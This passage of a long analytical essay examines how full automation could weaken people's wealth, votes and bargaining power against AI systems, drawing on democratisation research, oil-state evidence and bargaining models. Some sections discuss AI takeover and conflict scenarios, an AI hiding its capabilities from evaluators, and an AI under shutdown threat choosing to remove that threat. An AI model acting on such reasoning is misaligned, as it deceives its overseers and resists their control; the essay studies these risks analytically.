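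People's ability to buy some goods, such as land, depends on their relative wealth, even if nobody envies anyone. If every owner in the example spent the same proportion of their wealth on land, people could buy 49% of it after 100 years. After 200 years they could buy only 0.9%, despite being about 17,000 times richer than at the start. They could keep land they already owned, but later generations might have to buy or rent from far richer AI systems. So a person's wealth measured in chips is a poor guide to whether they could afford food and somewhere to live.

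Relative wealth also brings power. Mowshowitz accepts that people are often right to fear inequality for this reason, since the rich can pay for political campaigns, bribes and newspapers.

The aristocrats' decline shows that losing influence need not be a disaster. Matthew Barnett, replying to Kulveit and colleagues, notes that people generally do not regard that decline as a bad thing. A commenter on *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* adds that aristocrats were individuals, without a shared class interest in preventing their loss of power. An aristocrat who sold some land and bought railway shares could live very well while the aristocracy as a whole declined. But the industrialists who replaced them were also human, needed similar food and homes, and wanted courts that protected property, while AI systems might not share any of those needs or interests.

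People with a large income can live well as long as others respect their property. They need a large share of total wealth only if they must use it to defend that property themselves. Someone who owns a small house next to a billionaire's estate has almost none of the street's wealth, but the house is safe if the police would stop the billionaire from taking it.

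## Whether voters keep power when the state no longer needs their work

People who live on capital or public payments rely on a government to enforce their claims to that income. In a democracy, they can vote out a government that refuses. But several researchers argue that governments respect voters partly because they need people's taxes, labour and military service. If AI systems supplied all of these, elections might stop constraining governments, or stop happening. The histories of voting rights and oil states give people who don't yet have a vote good reason to worry, but are less alarming for established democracies unless AI also replaces soldiers and police.

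### The argument from the state's needs

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. States serve their citizens partly because they need citizens' taxes, labour and military service.
2. AI systems that did all productive work, and also policed and fought, would remove this need.
3. A state that loses one of its reasons for serving citizens will serve them less, unless something replaces that reason.
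4. States would therefore serve citizens less under full automation.

How much power citizens would lose when the state no longer needs their work depends on whether elections and courts would keep working without that need. If they would, citizens might barely notice the change, but otherwise citizens could lose nearly all their power.

People influence governments deliberately when they vote or protest, but also without trying, because a government that impoverishes its people loses revenue and recruits. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that this unintended influence may matter more than voting, and that people overlook it because every state so far has been subject to it. For example, a government that wants engineers and capable soldiers has to build schools, and educated people tend to demand a say in government. Kulveit and colleagues credit this process with helping to turn South Korea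 and Taiwan into democracies over two generations. A government funded by taxes from AI companies would lose little revenue if its people could not read.

Losses in one part of society could then spread to others. Suppose automation takes away most people's wages, and they vote for a monthly payment from the state. Their incomes recover, but they now rely on the state for money instead of funding it, and officials can threaten to stop the payment. The payment makes people more dependent on political power just as the state's reasons for listening to them are weakening.

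Changes in culture, which Kulveit and colleagues take to include beliefs, customs, art and news, could make it harder for voters to agree on a better remedy. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them. If AI systems wrote and circulated most of what people read, a harmful idea could outlast the communities it ruined. Companies that profit from automation could also fund persuasion, as tobacco companies did for decades, to win laws that help them automate further. Voters might ask the state to regulate AI-made media, but that would give officials more control over what voters hear. All of this could happen without an AI system seeking power or anyone planning the outcome.

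Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, reach a similar conclusion by comparing AI to oil. Their title refers to the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. They argue that governments and companies invest in people either because the investment is profitable or because people can threaten their hold on power. AI would remove the profit. A government could no longer recover the cost of a school from its pupils' future taxes, even if parents still wanted human teachers. A country that taxed AI companies heavily to support its people might also fall behind rivals that let those companies spend the money on more AI.

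The school example is less convincing in a working democracy. Governments already fund hospices because voters want them, even though the patients will never repay the cost in taxes. A government that no longer got a financial return from schools would close them only if voters had also lost their influence over it.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. They would take a shift towards the oil states' pattern as a sign that the intelligence curse had begun. But Norway is a democracy and Saudi Arabia is not, so we cannot tell from a government's sources of revenue alone whether its citizens still have power.

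### Why elites gave people the vote

In the nineteenth century, rich men who controlled European parliaments gave votes to poorer men who would predictably tax them. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that the rich did this to prevent revolution. The rich could have offered money instead, but the poor would have had no reason to believe the payments would continue.

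A simplified version of their model shows why. Suppose four fifths of people are poor and earn 10 a year each, while the rich earn 160, so the average is 40. The highest workable tax rate is 50%, because above that people would switch to work the government cannot tax. If the government taxed everyone at 50% and shared the money equally, a poor person would keep 5 and receive 20, for a total of 25. A revolution would destroy 60% of the country's capital and ruin the rich, but leave each poor person with 20 a year, twice what they have now.

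Revolution is possible only in some years, such as after a lost war. The rich can pay the tax in those years, but they have no reason to keep paying once the danger passes. If the danger returns one year in ten, a poor person gets 25 in that year and 10 in each of the other nine, an average of 11.5. Revolution would give them 20, so the rich must offer something more reliable than a temporary tax. They can offer the vote, which lets the poor set the tax every year, including years when revolution is impossible.

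If the danger of revolution returns eight years in ten, payments in those years can raise the average to 22, which is enough to prevent a revolution. The rich then keep their monopoly on power. A population that is always ready to revolt may therefore get money but no vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, introduced a welfare state decades before it became fully democratic in 1919. They also suggest that South Korea and Taiwan democratised late because early land reforms, prompted by fear of communism, had made both countries more equal. Kulveit and colleagues use South Korea and Taiwan as examples of how a state's needs lead to democracy, but on this account concessions also delayed democracy there.

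The exact point at which payments can replace votes is less certain than the two extreme cases. Acemoglu and Robinson amended their formal result in *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction* (2018), and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) is a comment on that amendment.

If the threat of revolution disappeared for good, the rich in this model would offer neither votes nor money, and the poor would stay at 10. That is a bleak prospect for people living under a dictatorship when AI arrives. People who can already vote would go on voting themselves 25 a year even if they could no longer threaten anyone, because the model assumes that nobody can take votes back. Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that coups happen, but think that it is hard to exclude people from politics once they have the vote and have formed parties.

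Whether AI endangers existing democracies therefore depends on why taking votes away is costly. In the example, each rich person has 100 a year under democracy and would have 160 without it. Strikes, riots and disobedient soldiers could easily cost them more than the extra 60. If machines did the work and kept order, those costs might almost disappear.

Owners of capital have always depended on other people's skill and labour, but the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that AI could end this dependence. Elites would then gain from dismantling reforms such as public education, and would have no reason to support a basic income. They might withdraw into households where machines provided everything they wanted. The power to strike would also pass from workers to AI companies, which could cut off a country's access to systems it relied on. Carvalho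 considers this scenario unlikely but catastrophic.

Carvalho's account explains why elites might want to end democracy better than how they would do it. Acemoglu and Robinson's model treats the rich as a single player, but in reality they compete with one another. The owner of a newspaper or a chain of hospitals might expect to lose everything in a dictatorship run by an AI company, and would then have good reason to defend elections. Carvalho's scenario is more plausible if AI concentrates wealth so much that few such rivals remain, as he thinks it might.

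### Evidence from Europe

Historians and economists disagree about how far fear of revolution explains Britain's voting reforms. Acemoglu and Robinson quote the prime minister Earl Grey, who said in 1831 that he was proposing reform to prevent the need for revolution. Osborne (2024) argues in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"* that they misinterpret Grey and make errors in presenting their evidence. Acemoglu and Robinson rely less on one man's words to explain the 1867 reform, which came about a year after riots in Hyde Park and gave working-class voters a majority in every urban constituency.

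Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, tested the theory across Europe between 1820 and 1938. They could not measure rulers' fear directly, so they counted revolutionary events in other countries. A revolution in a neighbouring country might encourage discontented people at home and alarm their rulers, even if nothing else at home had changed. Each additional event was associated with a rise of two percentage points in the share of men who could vote in neighbouring countries, and with 75% higher odds of a major voting reform there, which would raise a 5% chance to about 8%.

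Countries that were already close to reform might also have been near more revolutions, which would make fear look more important than it was. Aidt and Jensen allowed for differences in income, education, inequality and war, among other things. They calculated that unmeasured differences would have to matter at least 2.5 times as much as the measured ones to explain the whole result. This is good evidence that fear of revolution helped people win the vote, but it doesn't address how they kept it.

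Their version of the model also lets rulers respond to a threat with force. Rulers extend the vote only if repression would cost them more than democracy. In the earlier example, democracy costs each rich person 60 a year. If they value each year's income at nine tenths of the previous year's, that loss is worth 600 today. They would grant the vote if repression cost each of them 1,000, but would choose repression if AI police reduced that cost to 100.

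Surveillance can make repression easier without violence. People in this model revolt when they are confident enough that conditions favour them, and they need more confidence when their chance of winning is lower. If surveillance halved the chance that a revolt would succeed in good conditions, people would have to be twice as sure that conditions were good, so many revolts would never start.

### Oil states

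Oil states are a partial test of what happens when a government doesn't need its people's taxes. Political scientists call a country a "rentier state" if it lives mainly on resource income instead of its citizens' work.

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He found that countries whose oil exports were large relative to their economies were less democratic five years later, after allowing for their income, religion and earlier level of democracy. His evidence suggested that oil-rich governments reduced the demand for representation by taxing lightly and spending generously, and that some also spent more on internal security.

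Comparing different countries can mislead, however. Saudi Arabia has oil and no national elections, but it might have been an absolute monarchy without oil too. To avoid this problem, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over time in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), using data going back as far as 1800. They examined whether countries became less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals, and compared them with similar countries that had few resources. They found that resources did not promote dictatorship in the long run and may have helped democracy slightly.

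Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the effect of oil had changed. Foreign companies kept much of the profit until the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries. Using Haber and Menaldo's data, they found that oil did hinder democracy after those takeovers. Their reply is fairly persuasive, because oil can make a government less reliant on taxpayers only if the government receives the money. It also suggests that the effect of AI on politics will depend on who collects the profits. A country that bought all its AI services from abroad might lose its wage taxes without gaining other revenue to replace them.

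Living conditions can differ greatly between countries with similar resource income. Drago and Laine cite a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Each country received slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single autocratic ruler throughout that period. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. They fell from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea, where most people remained extremely poor while the president's circle kept the money.

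Eibl and Hertog attribute the generosity of Oman and most other Gulf monarchies to their rulers' fear of revolt. This resembles the case in Acemoglu and Robinson's model where rulers who face a persistent threat of revolt pay their citizens but don't give them the vote. Gulf citizens may be the closest present-day equivalent to a comfortable population whose work the state doesn't need. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, for example, citizens make up only about a tenth of the population, and foreigners do most of the work. The citizens live well, but they can't vote their rulers out. Drago and Laine doubt that even the payments are secure, since a ruler who no longer feared revolt could stop making them.

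Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials and a critical press, when it discovered oil. Its government put the oil money into a public fund now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Other evidence also suggests that earlier institutions matter. According to Drago and Laine, a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

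Norway's experience with oil is encouraging for today's democracies because, like Norway, they would have elections and courts in place before the new income arrived. But about 70% of the Norwegian government's revenue comes from sources other than oil, and the country still needs teachers, nurses and soldiers. Norway shows that voters can control a windfall that makes the state partly independent of their work. No oil state has been fully independent of its citizens' work, so we can't learn from oil states whether voters would keep control under full automation.

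### Reasons voters might keep their power

Institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them, and habit is only one reason. An official who ignores an election result risks prison if other officials respect it, so each official has a reason to obey the law as long as the others seem likely to. That reason doesn't depend on whether voters have jobs. A party that has lost an election also wants the next one to take place.

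Drago and Laine reply that incentives prevail in the long run. They cite the historian Ian Morris, who argues that farming pushed nearly all societies towards hierarchy and that industry later rewarded free and educated ones. But those changes took generations or longer. The historical pattern is compatible with voters keeping their power for decades after the state stops needing their work, which would leave time to pass laws that protect them.

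Countries also differ in how much they redistribute, and fear of revolt does not easily explain why. Before taxes and benefits, income inequality is almost the same in the United States, Britain and Finland, with Gini coefficients of 0.505, 0.508 and 0.512. After taxes and benefits, the coefficients are 0.395, 0.366 and 0.273. Ova (2026), in *Crisis without Collapse*, uses these numbers to show how much governments can choose to redistribute, but assumes that elites concede only what the threat of revolution requires. Rich Finns are unlikely to fear revolution so much more than rich Americans do. Elections, unions and shared ideas of fairness probably explain more of the difference, and some of these could survive automation.

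People who don't work, such as pensioners and the long-term unemployed, can already vote, but most of them once worked or have working relatives, so their case is weak evidence about a country where nobody works. The history of women's suffrage is better evidence. British suffragettes cut telegraph lines and bombed railway stations, but Acemoglu and Robinson do not think they posed a serious threat of revolution. They accept that women gained the vote mainly because attitudes had changed, which means that a group can win political rights without being able to overthrow the government.

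They explain this exception by pointing out that votes for women did little to move money from rich to poor. Under full automation, people without capital could use their votes to redistribute most of the national income, so owners would have much more to gain from cancelling those votes than British men had from denying votes to women. Changed attitudes might still protect voters, but they would have to overcome a far stronger motive.

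Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes disempowerment worse, and largely omit social responses that could slow or reverse it, such as strikes, new parties and open conflict. Hollywood writers, for example, went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that many of the people AI displaces will be skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the machine-breakers of the nineteenth century. He also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union, China and the United States have such different institutions. Disempowerment might then be severe in one country and mild in another, rather than global and permanent as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

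Jedlička is right that a population losing its livelihood is unlikely to stay passive, which is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would happen smoothly. His objection is less reassuring about what happens once people's work is no longer needed. Writers can strike because studios still need scripts from people, but they would lose that leverage once AI could write everything a studio wanted to film. Resistance is most likely to succeed if it wins lasting rights while employers and governments still need people. Differences between countries may also shrink if those that automate most aggressively become much richer or stronger than the rest, though Norway has kept a generous welfare state for decades without being a great power.

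### AI police and soldiers

Rulers have always needed people to arrest protesters, guard prisons and, if it comes to that, fire on crowds. Kulveit and colleagues identify two ways this dependence protects ordinary people. If a government badly mistreats the groups it recruits soldiers from, the soldiers may overthrow it or let others do so. Individual soldiers and police officers can also refuse orders. When Germany's old elite conceded full democracy after the First World War, parts of the army were in revolt.

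Norms among officials can also restrain a ruler. A clerk can leak an illegal order, and a judge can rule against the government that appointed her. They don't need to be heroes, because a ruler needs thousands of officials to cooperate, and a fairly small number of refusals can cause serious trouble. If AI systems replaced these officials, a ruler might need only a few technicians to cooperate.

The fewer people a ruler needs, the more cheaply he can buy their loyalty. With $1 billion, he could pay 100,000 soldiers a bonus of $10,000 each. If 100 people could run an equally powerful force of drones and robots, he could pay each of them $10 million. Drago and Laine draw a parallel with the shift from bronze to iron weapons. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite could have bronze weapons, and that elite dominated the battlefield. Iron later made it possible to arm whole infantries, and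 power and wealth spread more widely. Automated weapons could reverse that change if a small group controlled the factories and the software.

AI could also stop protest before any soldier had to choose a side. Kulveit and colleagues warn that surveillance systems might identify organisers early. People are more willing to join a protest when they know that many others will come. Ova models this by contrasting a public square, where everyone can see the crowd, with personalised news feeds, where people may share a grievance without realising how many others do. In the same model, revolt becomes possible only after a sharp fall in living standards, and only for about four to nine years, until people get used to being poorer. A government facing mass job loss might therefore need its machines to keep order for less than a decade. These results depend on Ova's assumptions about how people adapt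 and what they see. Social media can also help organisers gather a crowd quickly.

The strongest reason to doubt that today's democracies would last under full automation is that their rulers could have armies that obey any order. Norway's voters kept control of their oil, but Norway's rulers never had such an army. Courts and elections can constrain a government only if someone will act against it when it ignores them, and until now that has always depended on people.

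AI soldiers, however, might refuse to fire on a peaceful march more reliably than frightened conscripts do, if their developers trained them to follow the constitution. But anyone who could secretly retrain them could remove that refusal, so the protection would last only if no single person or faction had that ability. Carvalho similarly argues that, for AI in general, it matters who controls the people who control the systems. If nobody could retrain the soldiers at all, elections would be safe from a human coup only as long as the AI systems themselves kept defending them.

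## Bargaining power: when AI systems gain from treating people well

An AI system that cared nothing for people might still treat them well if it gained by doing so. Similarly, a landlord with no affection for his tenants will mend their roofs if they would otherwise leave before the harvest. Bargaining theory gives limited reassurance about how much people could get this way. A deal leaves each side at least as well off as it would be without one, but that can be much worse off than it was before the two sides met.

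### What a bargain guarantees

Suppose a farmer earns 50 a year beside a river. A mining company arrives upstream and diverts most of the water, which cuts her earnings to 20. The company earns 60 a year. If it could also use her land, the two of them would make 100 together, so a deal would create an extra 20 a year to share.

The farmer's disagreement point, what she would have if bargaining failed, is 20, and the company's is 60. In 1950 John Nash proposed that two parties will choose the division that maximises the product of their gains over these points. If she receives y of the 100 being divided, she gains y − 20 and the company gains 40 − y. The product is largest when y is 30, so she gets 30 and the company gets 70, each 10 more than without a deal.

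The agreement is peaceful, wastes nothing and suits both sides, yet the farmer earns 20 a year less than she did before the company came. Nash's solution does not depend on the 50 she used to earn. A later version allows for differences in bargaining power, such as those from patience or speed. If the company had 90% of the power, the farmer would get a tenth of the extra 20 and end up with 22. The company could never bargain her below 20, but it could lower that minimum by diverting more water.

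### Dividing resources with an AI

Aydin Mohseni applied this reasoning to people and AI in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*. In biology, a mutualism is a relationship in which both partners do better than they would without each other. For people, that means doing better than they did before AI.

In the model, the human population and the AI population divide one unit of resources, such as land, energy and materials. The AI has to act as if it pursues goals, but it need not have feelings or experiences.

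| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | The share of resources people get |
| θ (theta) | The AI's independence, meaning the fraction of its productivity that would remain without human cooperation |
| κ (kappa) | The AI's capability, meaning how much it achieves towards its goal with each unit of resources |
| γ (gamma) | The cost people can impose on the AI if bargaining fails, as a fraction of the most it could achieve |
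| δ (delta) | The cost to people if bargaining fails, as a fraction of their pre-AI payoff |

People need a minimum share of resources to keep supplying what the AI needs from them, since workers need food, homes and roads. If they get at least this share, the AI achieves κ with each unit it keeps. If they get less, it achieves only κ × θ per unit.

An AI that does not care about people can either take everything and manage without them, which achieves κ × θ, or leave them a share x and keep their cooperation, which achieves κ × (1 − x). The second option is better for the AI only if x is less than 1 − θ, so it will give up at most that share in return for human cooperation.

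This condition doesn't depend on capability because capability multiplies both options equally. If θ is 0.6, an AI with a capability of 10 achieves 6 alone, and also achieves 6 if it gives people 40% of the resources and keeps their help. With a capability of 1,000, it achieves 600 either way. A more capable AI gains more from cooperation but also achieves more alone, so it becomes less generous only if it also comes to need people less.

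Whether 1 − θ is enough depends on how productive resources are. Suppose AI makes them five times as productive when people use them. People had all the resources before AI, so a fifth of them would now restore the baseline. If the threshold share is 0.1, exchange can keep people above the baseline only while θ is below 0.8. At a θ of 0.85, the AI would still give people 10% of the resources to keep them working, because it would achieve 15% less without their work. But it would refuse to give them the 20% they need to reach the baseline.

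At a θ of 1, the AI gains nothing from human cooperation, and people's only leverage is the harm they could do. If bargaining failed, the AI would achieve κ × (1 − γ), so it would accept any deal that left people a share smaller than γ. People would need to be able to destroy or block more than a fifth of what the AI could achieve (a γ above 0.2). The two kinds of leverage add together, so with a θ of 0.9 and a γ of 0.15, the AI would give up as much as 0.25, which is more than the 0.2 people need.

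Capability does matter for threats, because a fixed amount of damage is a smaller share of what a more capable AI could achieve. If people could destroy data centres worth 100 to an AI that could achieve 400, γ would be 0.25. If the AI could achieve 4,000, the same damage would make γ only 0.025. A threat that grew with the AI, such as cutting off all its electricity, would not weaken in this way. But an AI that shared resources only because of a threat would do better if people did not exist, so Mohseni does not count this as a mutualism.

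### How much of the gain people get

An AI willing to give up a share of 1 − θ might not have to give up that much. Mohseni measures people's payoff as 1 − e^(−sx), where x is the amount of resources they have and s is how productive those resources are in human hands, so each extra unit adds less as people get more. Before AI, s and x were both 1, so the baseline payoff was about 0.63. If δ is 0.5, people would be left with half of that, about 0.32, if bargaining failed.

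Suppose the AI still needs people a great deal, with a θ of 0.3, and s is 5 as before. If the two sides have equal bargaining power, Nash's solution gives people about 30% of the resources and a payoff of 0.77, well above the baseline. If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, people get only the threshold share of 0.1, the least that keeps them able to work, and a payoff of about 0.39. Before AI, they would have had the same payoff with half their resources. They accept because refusing would leave them with only 0.32.

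Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of assumptions. In 62% of them, some division would have left both sides above their baselines even if the AI did not care about people. The division they actually reached did so in only 37%, because of the AI's bargaining power. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, so they are not probabilities. The contrast between extremes is more informative. Exchange worked in 99.6% of cases where the AI's independence, its bargaining power and people's cost of conflict were all low, but in only 4.1% where all three were high.

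### Suppliers who can be undercut

People might also have to bargain as many separate groups. Suppose AI systems cannot do without a certain part, and two countries could each supply all of it. If the first asks for a payoff of 0.8, the second can win the contract by asking for 0.75. They keep undercutting each other until the payoff falls to 0.32, which is what each would have without a deal. Both are then well below the baseline, however badly AI systems need the part.

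Dependence therefore protects only people who control a chokepoint, meaning something the AI cannot get from anyone else. The two countries could create one by agreeing to sell jointly, though each would be tempted to break the agreement by undercutting the other. The result also assumes that one supplier can meet all of the AI's demand. If the AI needed everything both countries could make, neither would have to cut its price. So undercutting is a greater danger when AI needs only a few people than when it needs most of them.

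Competition can also help people. If several AI systems wanted human cooperation and people could work with only one, the systems would raise their offers until people got a share of 1 − θ. At a θ of 0.5, people would get half the resources and a payoff of 0.92. At 0.85, they would get a share of 0.15 and a payoff of 0.53, which is below the baseline. Competition gives people the full value of what they supply, but that value still falls as AI becomes more independent. Copies of one model, or systems run by one company, might not compete.

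Some people could keep their leverage long after others had lost it. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5% of the population controls what the AI depends on, such as chips and their supply chain. This elite stays above its baseline until θ reaches about 0.92, even if the AI cares about nobody. Everyone else is below their baseline at a θ of 0.5. However, the example assumes that everyone else has less bargaining power than the elite and more to lose from conflict. If they had the same bargaining power as the elite and no more to lose, they would also be above their baseline at 0.5.

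Governments could keep leverage over AI by controlling chips and data centres, but that leverage would belong to whoever controlled the chips. A citizen of a country with no chip factories would benefit only if the people in control chose to share the gains, or if someone could force them to.

### Promises from a party that is growing stronger

Even a good bargain may not last if one side's power is rising. Suppose people and an AI have 100 a year to divide for ten years. If they fight, the winner takes everything, but the fighting destroys a fifth of it, leaving 80 a year. People have a 70% chance of winning today, so fighting would give them an expected 56 a year and the AI 24. Both would prefer a peaceful split of 60 for people and 40 for the AI.

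Now suppose the AI will be so much stronger next year that people's chance of winning will fall to 20%. From then on, people could expect only 16 a year from fighting and the AI could expect 64, so it would no longer settle for 40. Even if it gave people the entire 100 this year, they could expect only 244 over the decade, compared with 560 from fighting now. A promise of 60 a year would prevent the conflict, but nothing would make the AI keep it.

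This is a commitment problem. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) argues that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several kinds of war that both sides would have preferred to avoid. He finds the same mechanism in Acemoglu and Robinson's work on democracy, where the rich cannot credibly promise to keep paying the poor once the danger of revolution has passed.

A slower shift is much less dangerous. If people's chance of winning fell only from 70% to 69%, they would lose about 7 over the rest of the decade by waiting a year. The AI could compensate them from the 20 a year that peace saves. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, expects shifts in AI's power to be abrupt, because more data and compute can produce sudden jumps in ability and because AI systems might improve themselves. He proposes limiting how much AI capabilities can increase. In the example, such a limit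 would help if it turned one large loss of human power into many small ones.

People might halt the development of more independent AI instead of fighting. In Mohseni's version of the problem, they do this whenever the later bargain would leave them worse off than the present one. Halting can be wasteful, because a different later bargain might have been better for both sides. In one example with an AI that does not care about people, wasteful halts happen in 65% of the later situations tested. None would happen if the AI could commit in advance to a later division.

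People also need to know when to stop, and a capable AI may have a reason to hide its abilities from them. Suppose evaluators catch 30% of attempts to hide abilities, and an AI values being allowed to continue at 10. Hiding is then worth 7 on average, so the AI will hide if the drawbacks of doing so amount to less than 7. An AI that wished people well would have the same incentive if it valued continuing, so catching a system hiding its abilities would not prove that it was hostile. Mohseni advises against basing the decision to halt on capability alone, since that gives every capable system a reason to appear weak. The result applies when highly capable systems are fairly rare, because otherwise people would not trust a low score.

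Ordinary commerce has commitment problems too. A buyer may fail to pay, or a seller may take the money and send nothing. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) points to credit cards, consumer protection rules and government-backed currency as partial solutions. These work because a bank or a court can overrule both parties. If AI systems became too powerful for any court to overrule, people would need another way to hold them to their promises.

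People may be able to inspect an AI system to see whether it means to keep a commitment, which they cannot do with a king who signs a treaty. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggests that interpretability tools, which researchers use to study how a model works internally, could make commitments verifiable. These tools would still have to work on later systems that might be able to evade them. People would also have to negotiate the terms of any commitment, and they would probably get better terms while AI still needed people.

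A permanent threat of shutdown would be a poor substitute for AI systems gaining from treating people well. Powell notes that states may prefer war if deterring an enemy indefinitely would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat. By the same reasoning, an AI under constant threat of shutdown might decide that removing the threat was worth the risk.

### How far to trust the model

AI can become more capable without becoming more independent, although Mohseni assumes that the two rise together. A system might become a thousand times better at mathematics and still need an electrician to repair its cooling pumps. Its κ would rise while its θ stayed the same. AI's dependence on people would end if AI could do all human work and robots could run the whole supply chain for chips, but it might never end if new tasks that only people could do kept appearing. People's leverage therefore depends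 on the essential jobs AI is worst at, and is hard to judge from impressive results elsewhere.

The model also treats AI as one party for most purposes. Goldstein argues that AI systems would not need a government to act together. They could vote online, pool digital money, go on strike or work through large AI-run corporations. But they might side with different groups of people, as soldiers and companies do now. Mixed groups of humans and AI systems would then bargain with each other, and the model's division into two sides would be misleading.

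If AI systems remained obedient tools, everyone else would be bargaining with the people who controlled the AI. The same arithmetic would apply, with θ measuring how well those people could manage without everyone else. A ruler with AI workers and an AI army might have a θ close to 1. People would then have to rely on the ruler's goodwill or on their own ability to harm the ruler's interests.

The conclusion that people end up worse off than before AI also depends on conflict over resources. If an AI could get everything it wanted from asteroids, people would lose nothing when bargaining failed, so their δ would be 0. They would keep their pre-AI standard of living whether or not the AI needed them. Mohseni accepts this, but points out that δ can be positive without violence. An AI could leave people poorer by legally outbidding them for farmland and electricity.

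The model's main calculations set γ to zero, which gives the AI a very strong fallback position. If bargaining fails, the AI has the use of all resources, yet people still have half their former payoff when δ is 0.5, which would presumably require some land and energy. If people could keep 30% of all resources in a breakdown, even a fully independent AI would have only 70% to work with, equivalent to a γ of 0.3. The AI would then gain by giving people better technology in exchange for some of their resources, and people could end up above the baseline. Property that is hard to seize therefore gives its owners bargaining power, even if they never threaten anyone.

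Growth would reduce the leverage people need. If AI made resources 50 times as productive when people use them, people would need only 2% of them to match the baseline, and a γ of 0.03 would be enough. Mohseni replies that growth gives an AI no reason to leave even 2% to people it neither needs nor cares about. That is right if people have no leverage, but growth helps them considerably if they have some. However, technology can reduce the land and food a person needs only up to a point.

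None of this would help much against an AI vastly stronger than people. Goldstein leaves such systems out of his analysis because the stronger side loses less from conflict as the gap in power widens, so it has less reason to bargain.

### Partnerships that last

In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) argues that people remain indispensable, and keep their bargaining power at work and in politics, if companies build AI that lets people do things they could not do before, but lose that power if the AI copies what they already do. He accepts that the output of a fully automated economy could be shared widely, but warns that the people receiving it would be in a weak bargaining position.

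In the model's terms, a device that helped a nurse diagnose rare diseases would raise s without raising θ, while a robot nurse would raise θ. Building more devices like the first would preserve people's leverage for longer. But a hospital that can save money with robots has little reason to consider how its choice affects nurses' bargaining power. And even if hospitals could not run without nurses, an individual nurse could be easy to undercut. So technology that complements workers helps people only if enough employers keep choosing it and the workers they need are scarce or bargain together.

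Mitochondria and their host cells are an encouraging example of a lasting partnership between unequals. Mitochondria, which supply most of the energy in human cells, descend from bacteria that began living inside another cell almost two billion years ago. Neither partner can now survive without the other.

This partnership lasted, but the host gained most of the control. Mitochondria, and the chloroplasts that capture sunlight in plant cells, have fewer than 5% of the genes found in their free-living relatives. Many of the other genes moved to the host's nucleus. According to *Mitochondria and Epigenetic Regulation*, human mitochondria now carry the instructions for only 13 proteins. The nucleus holds the instructions for nearly all the other proteins that mitochondria use.

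Some hosts have lost their mitochondria entirely. Karnkowska and Hampl (2016), in *The curious case of vanishing mitochondria*, describe *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism that has none. Its relatives in low-oxygen environments no longer use mitochondria for energy in the usual way, but still need the remnants to help make iron-sulphur clusters. *Monocercomonoides* uses a bacterial system for this instead. *Genomics of Preaxostyla Flagellates Illuminates the Path Towards the Loss of Mitochondria* reports that several related species also lack mitochondria, and that the loss happened at least 100 million years ago. In the model's terms, θ had reached 1 for these hosts, and they have thrived since.

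Partners that cannot live apart may not benefit from their relationship. *Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts* (Lynch, Joshi and González-Casanova, 2026) modelled hosts and the smaller organisms living inside them, where neither could survive alone. The smaller partner often evolved to exploit the host, and the host often ended up no better off than before the two began to evolve together. As *Can a Symbiont (Also) Be Food?* describes, an alga that lives inside the single-celled *Paramecium bursaria* may do worse there than living free. People could similarly become unable to live without AI while being worse off than before it existed.

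Lynch and colleagues found that the partners' interests were more likely to align when the smaller partner passed only from parent to offspring, and so could not spread to other hosts. Even then, the smaller partner evolved to exploit its host if the host population was too small. The comparison with AI is loose, but it suggests that a system whose survival depended on one town's would have more reason to keep the town prosperous than a system that could copy itself elsewhere.

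The biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg argue that humans and AI might one day function as a single evolutionary individual, and that whether this goes well depends on how societies govern AI (described in the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence*). In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) adds that people could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate, and that having created AI would not protect them. He imagines companies that keep all their routines and knowledge in AI systems, so that a copied system could start a new branch and recruit people to staff it. Such companies would tend to keep workers who complied with the system.

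People and domesticated animals have another lasting partnership, in which people are the stronger side. Mohseni notes that if people became the domesticated partner, they might survive and even do well, but AI would decide how they lived. At present, people are closer to the breeders. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* explains that animal breeders stayed in control because the traits they bred for did not make the animals harder to control. Developers select AI systems for intelligence, which may make the systems harder to control.

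These biological partnerships all developed without either partner planning ahead. The ancestors of mitochondria could not foresee the consequences of losing their genes, or refuse to lose them. While AI still depends on people, people can decide which work and resources to keep in human hands.

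## What AI needs from people, and what people would lose without AI

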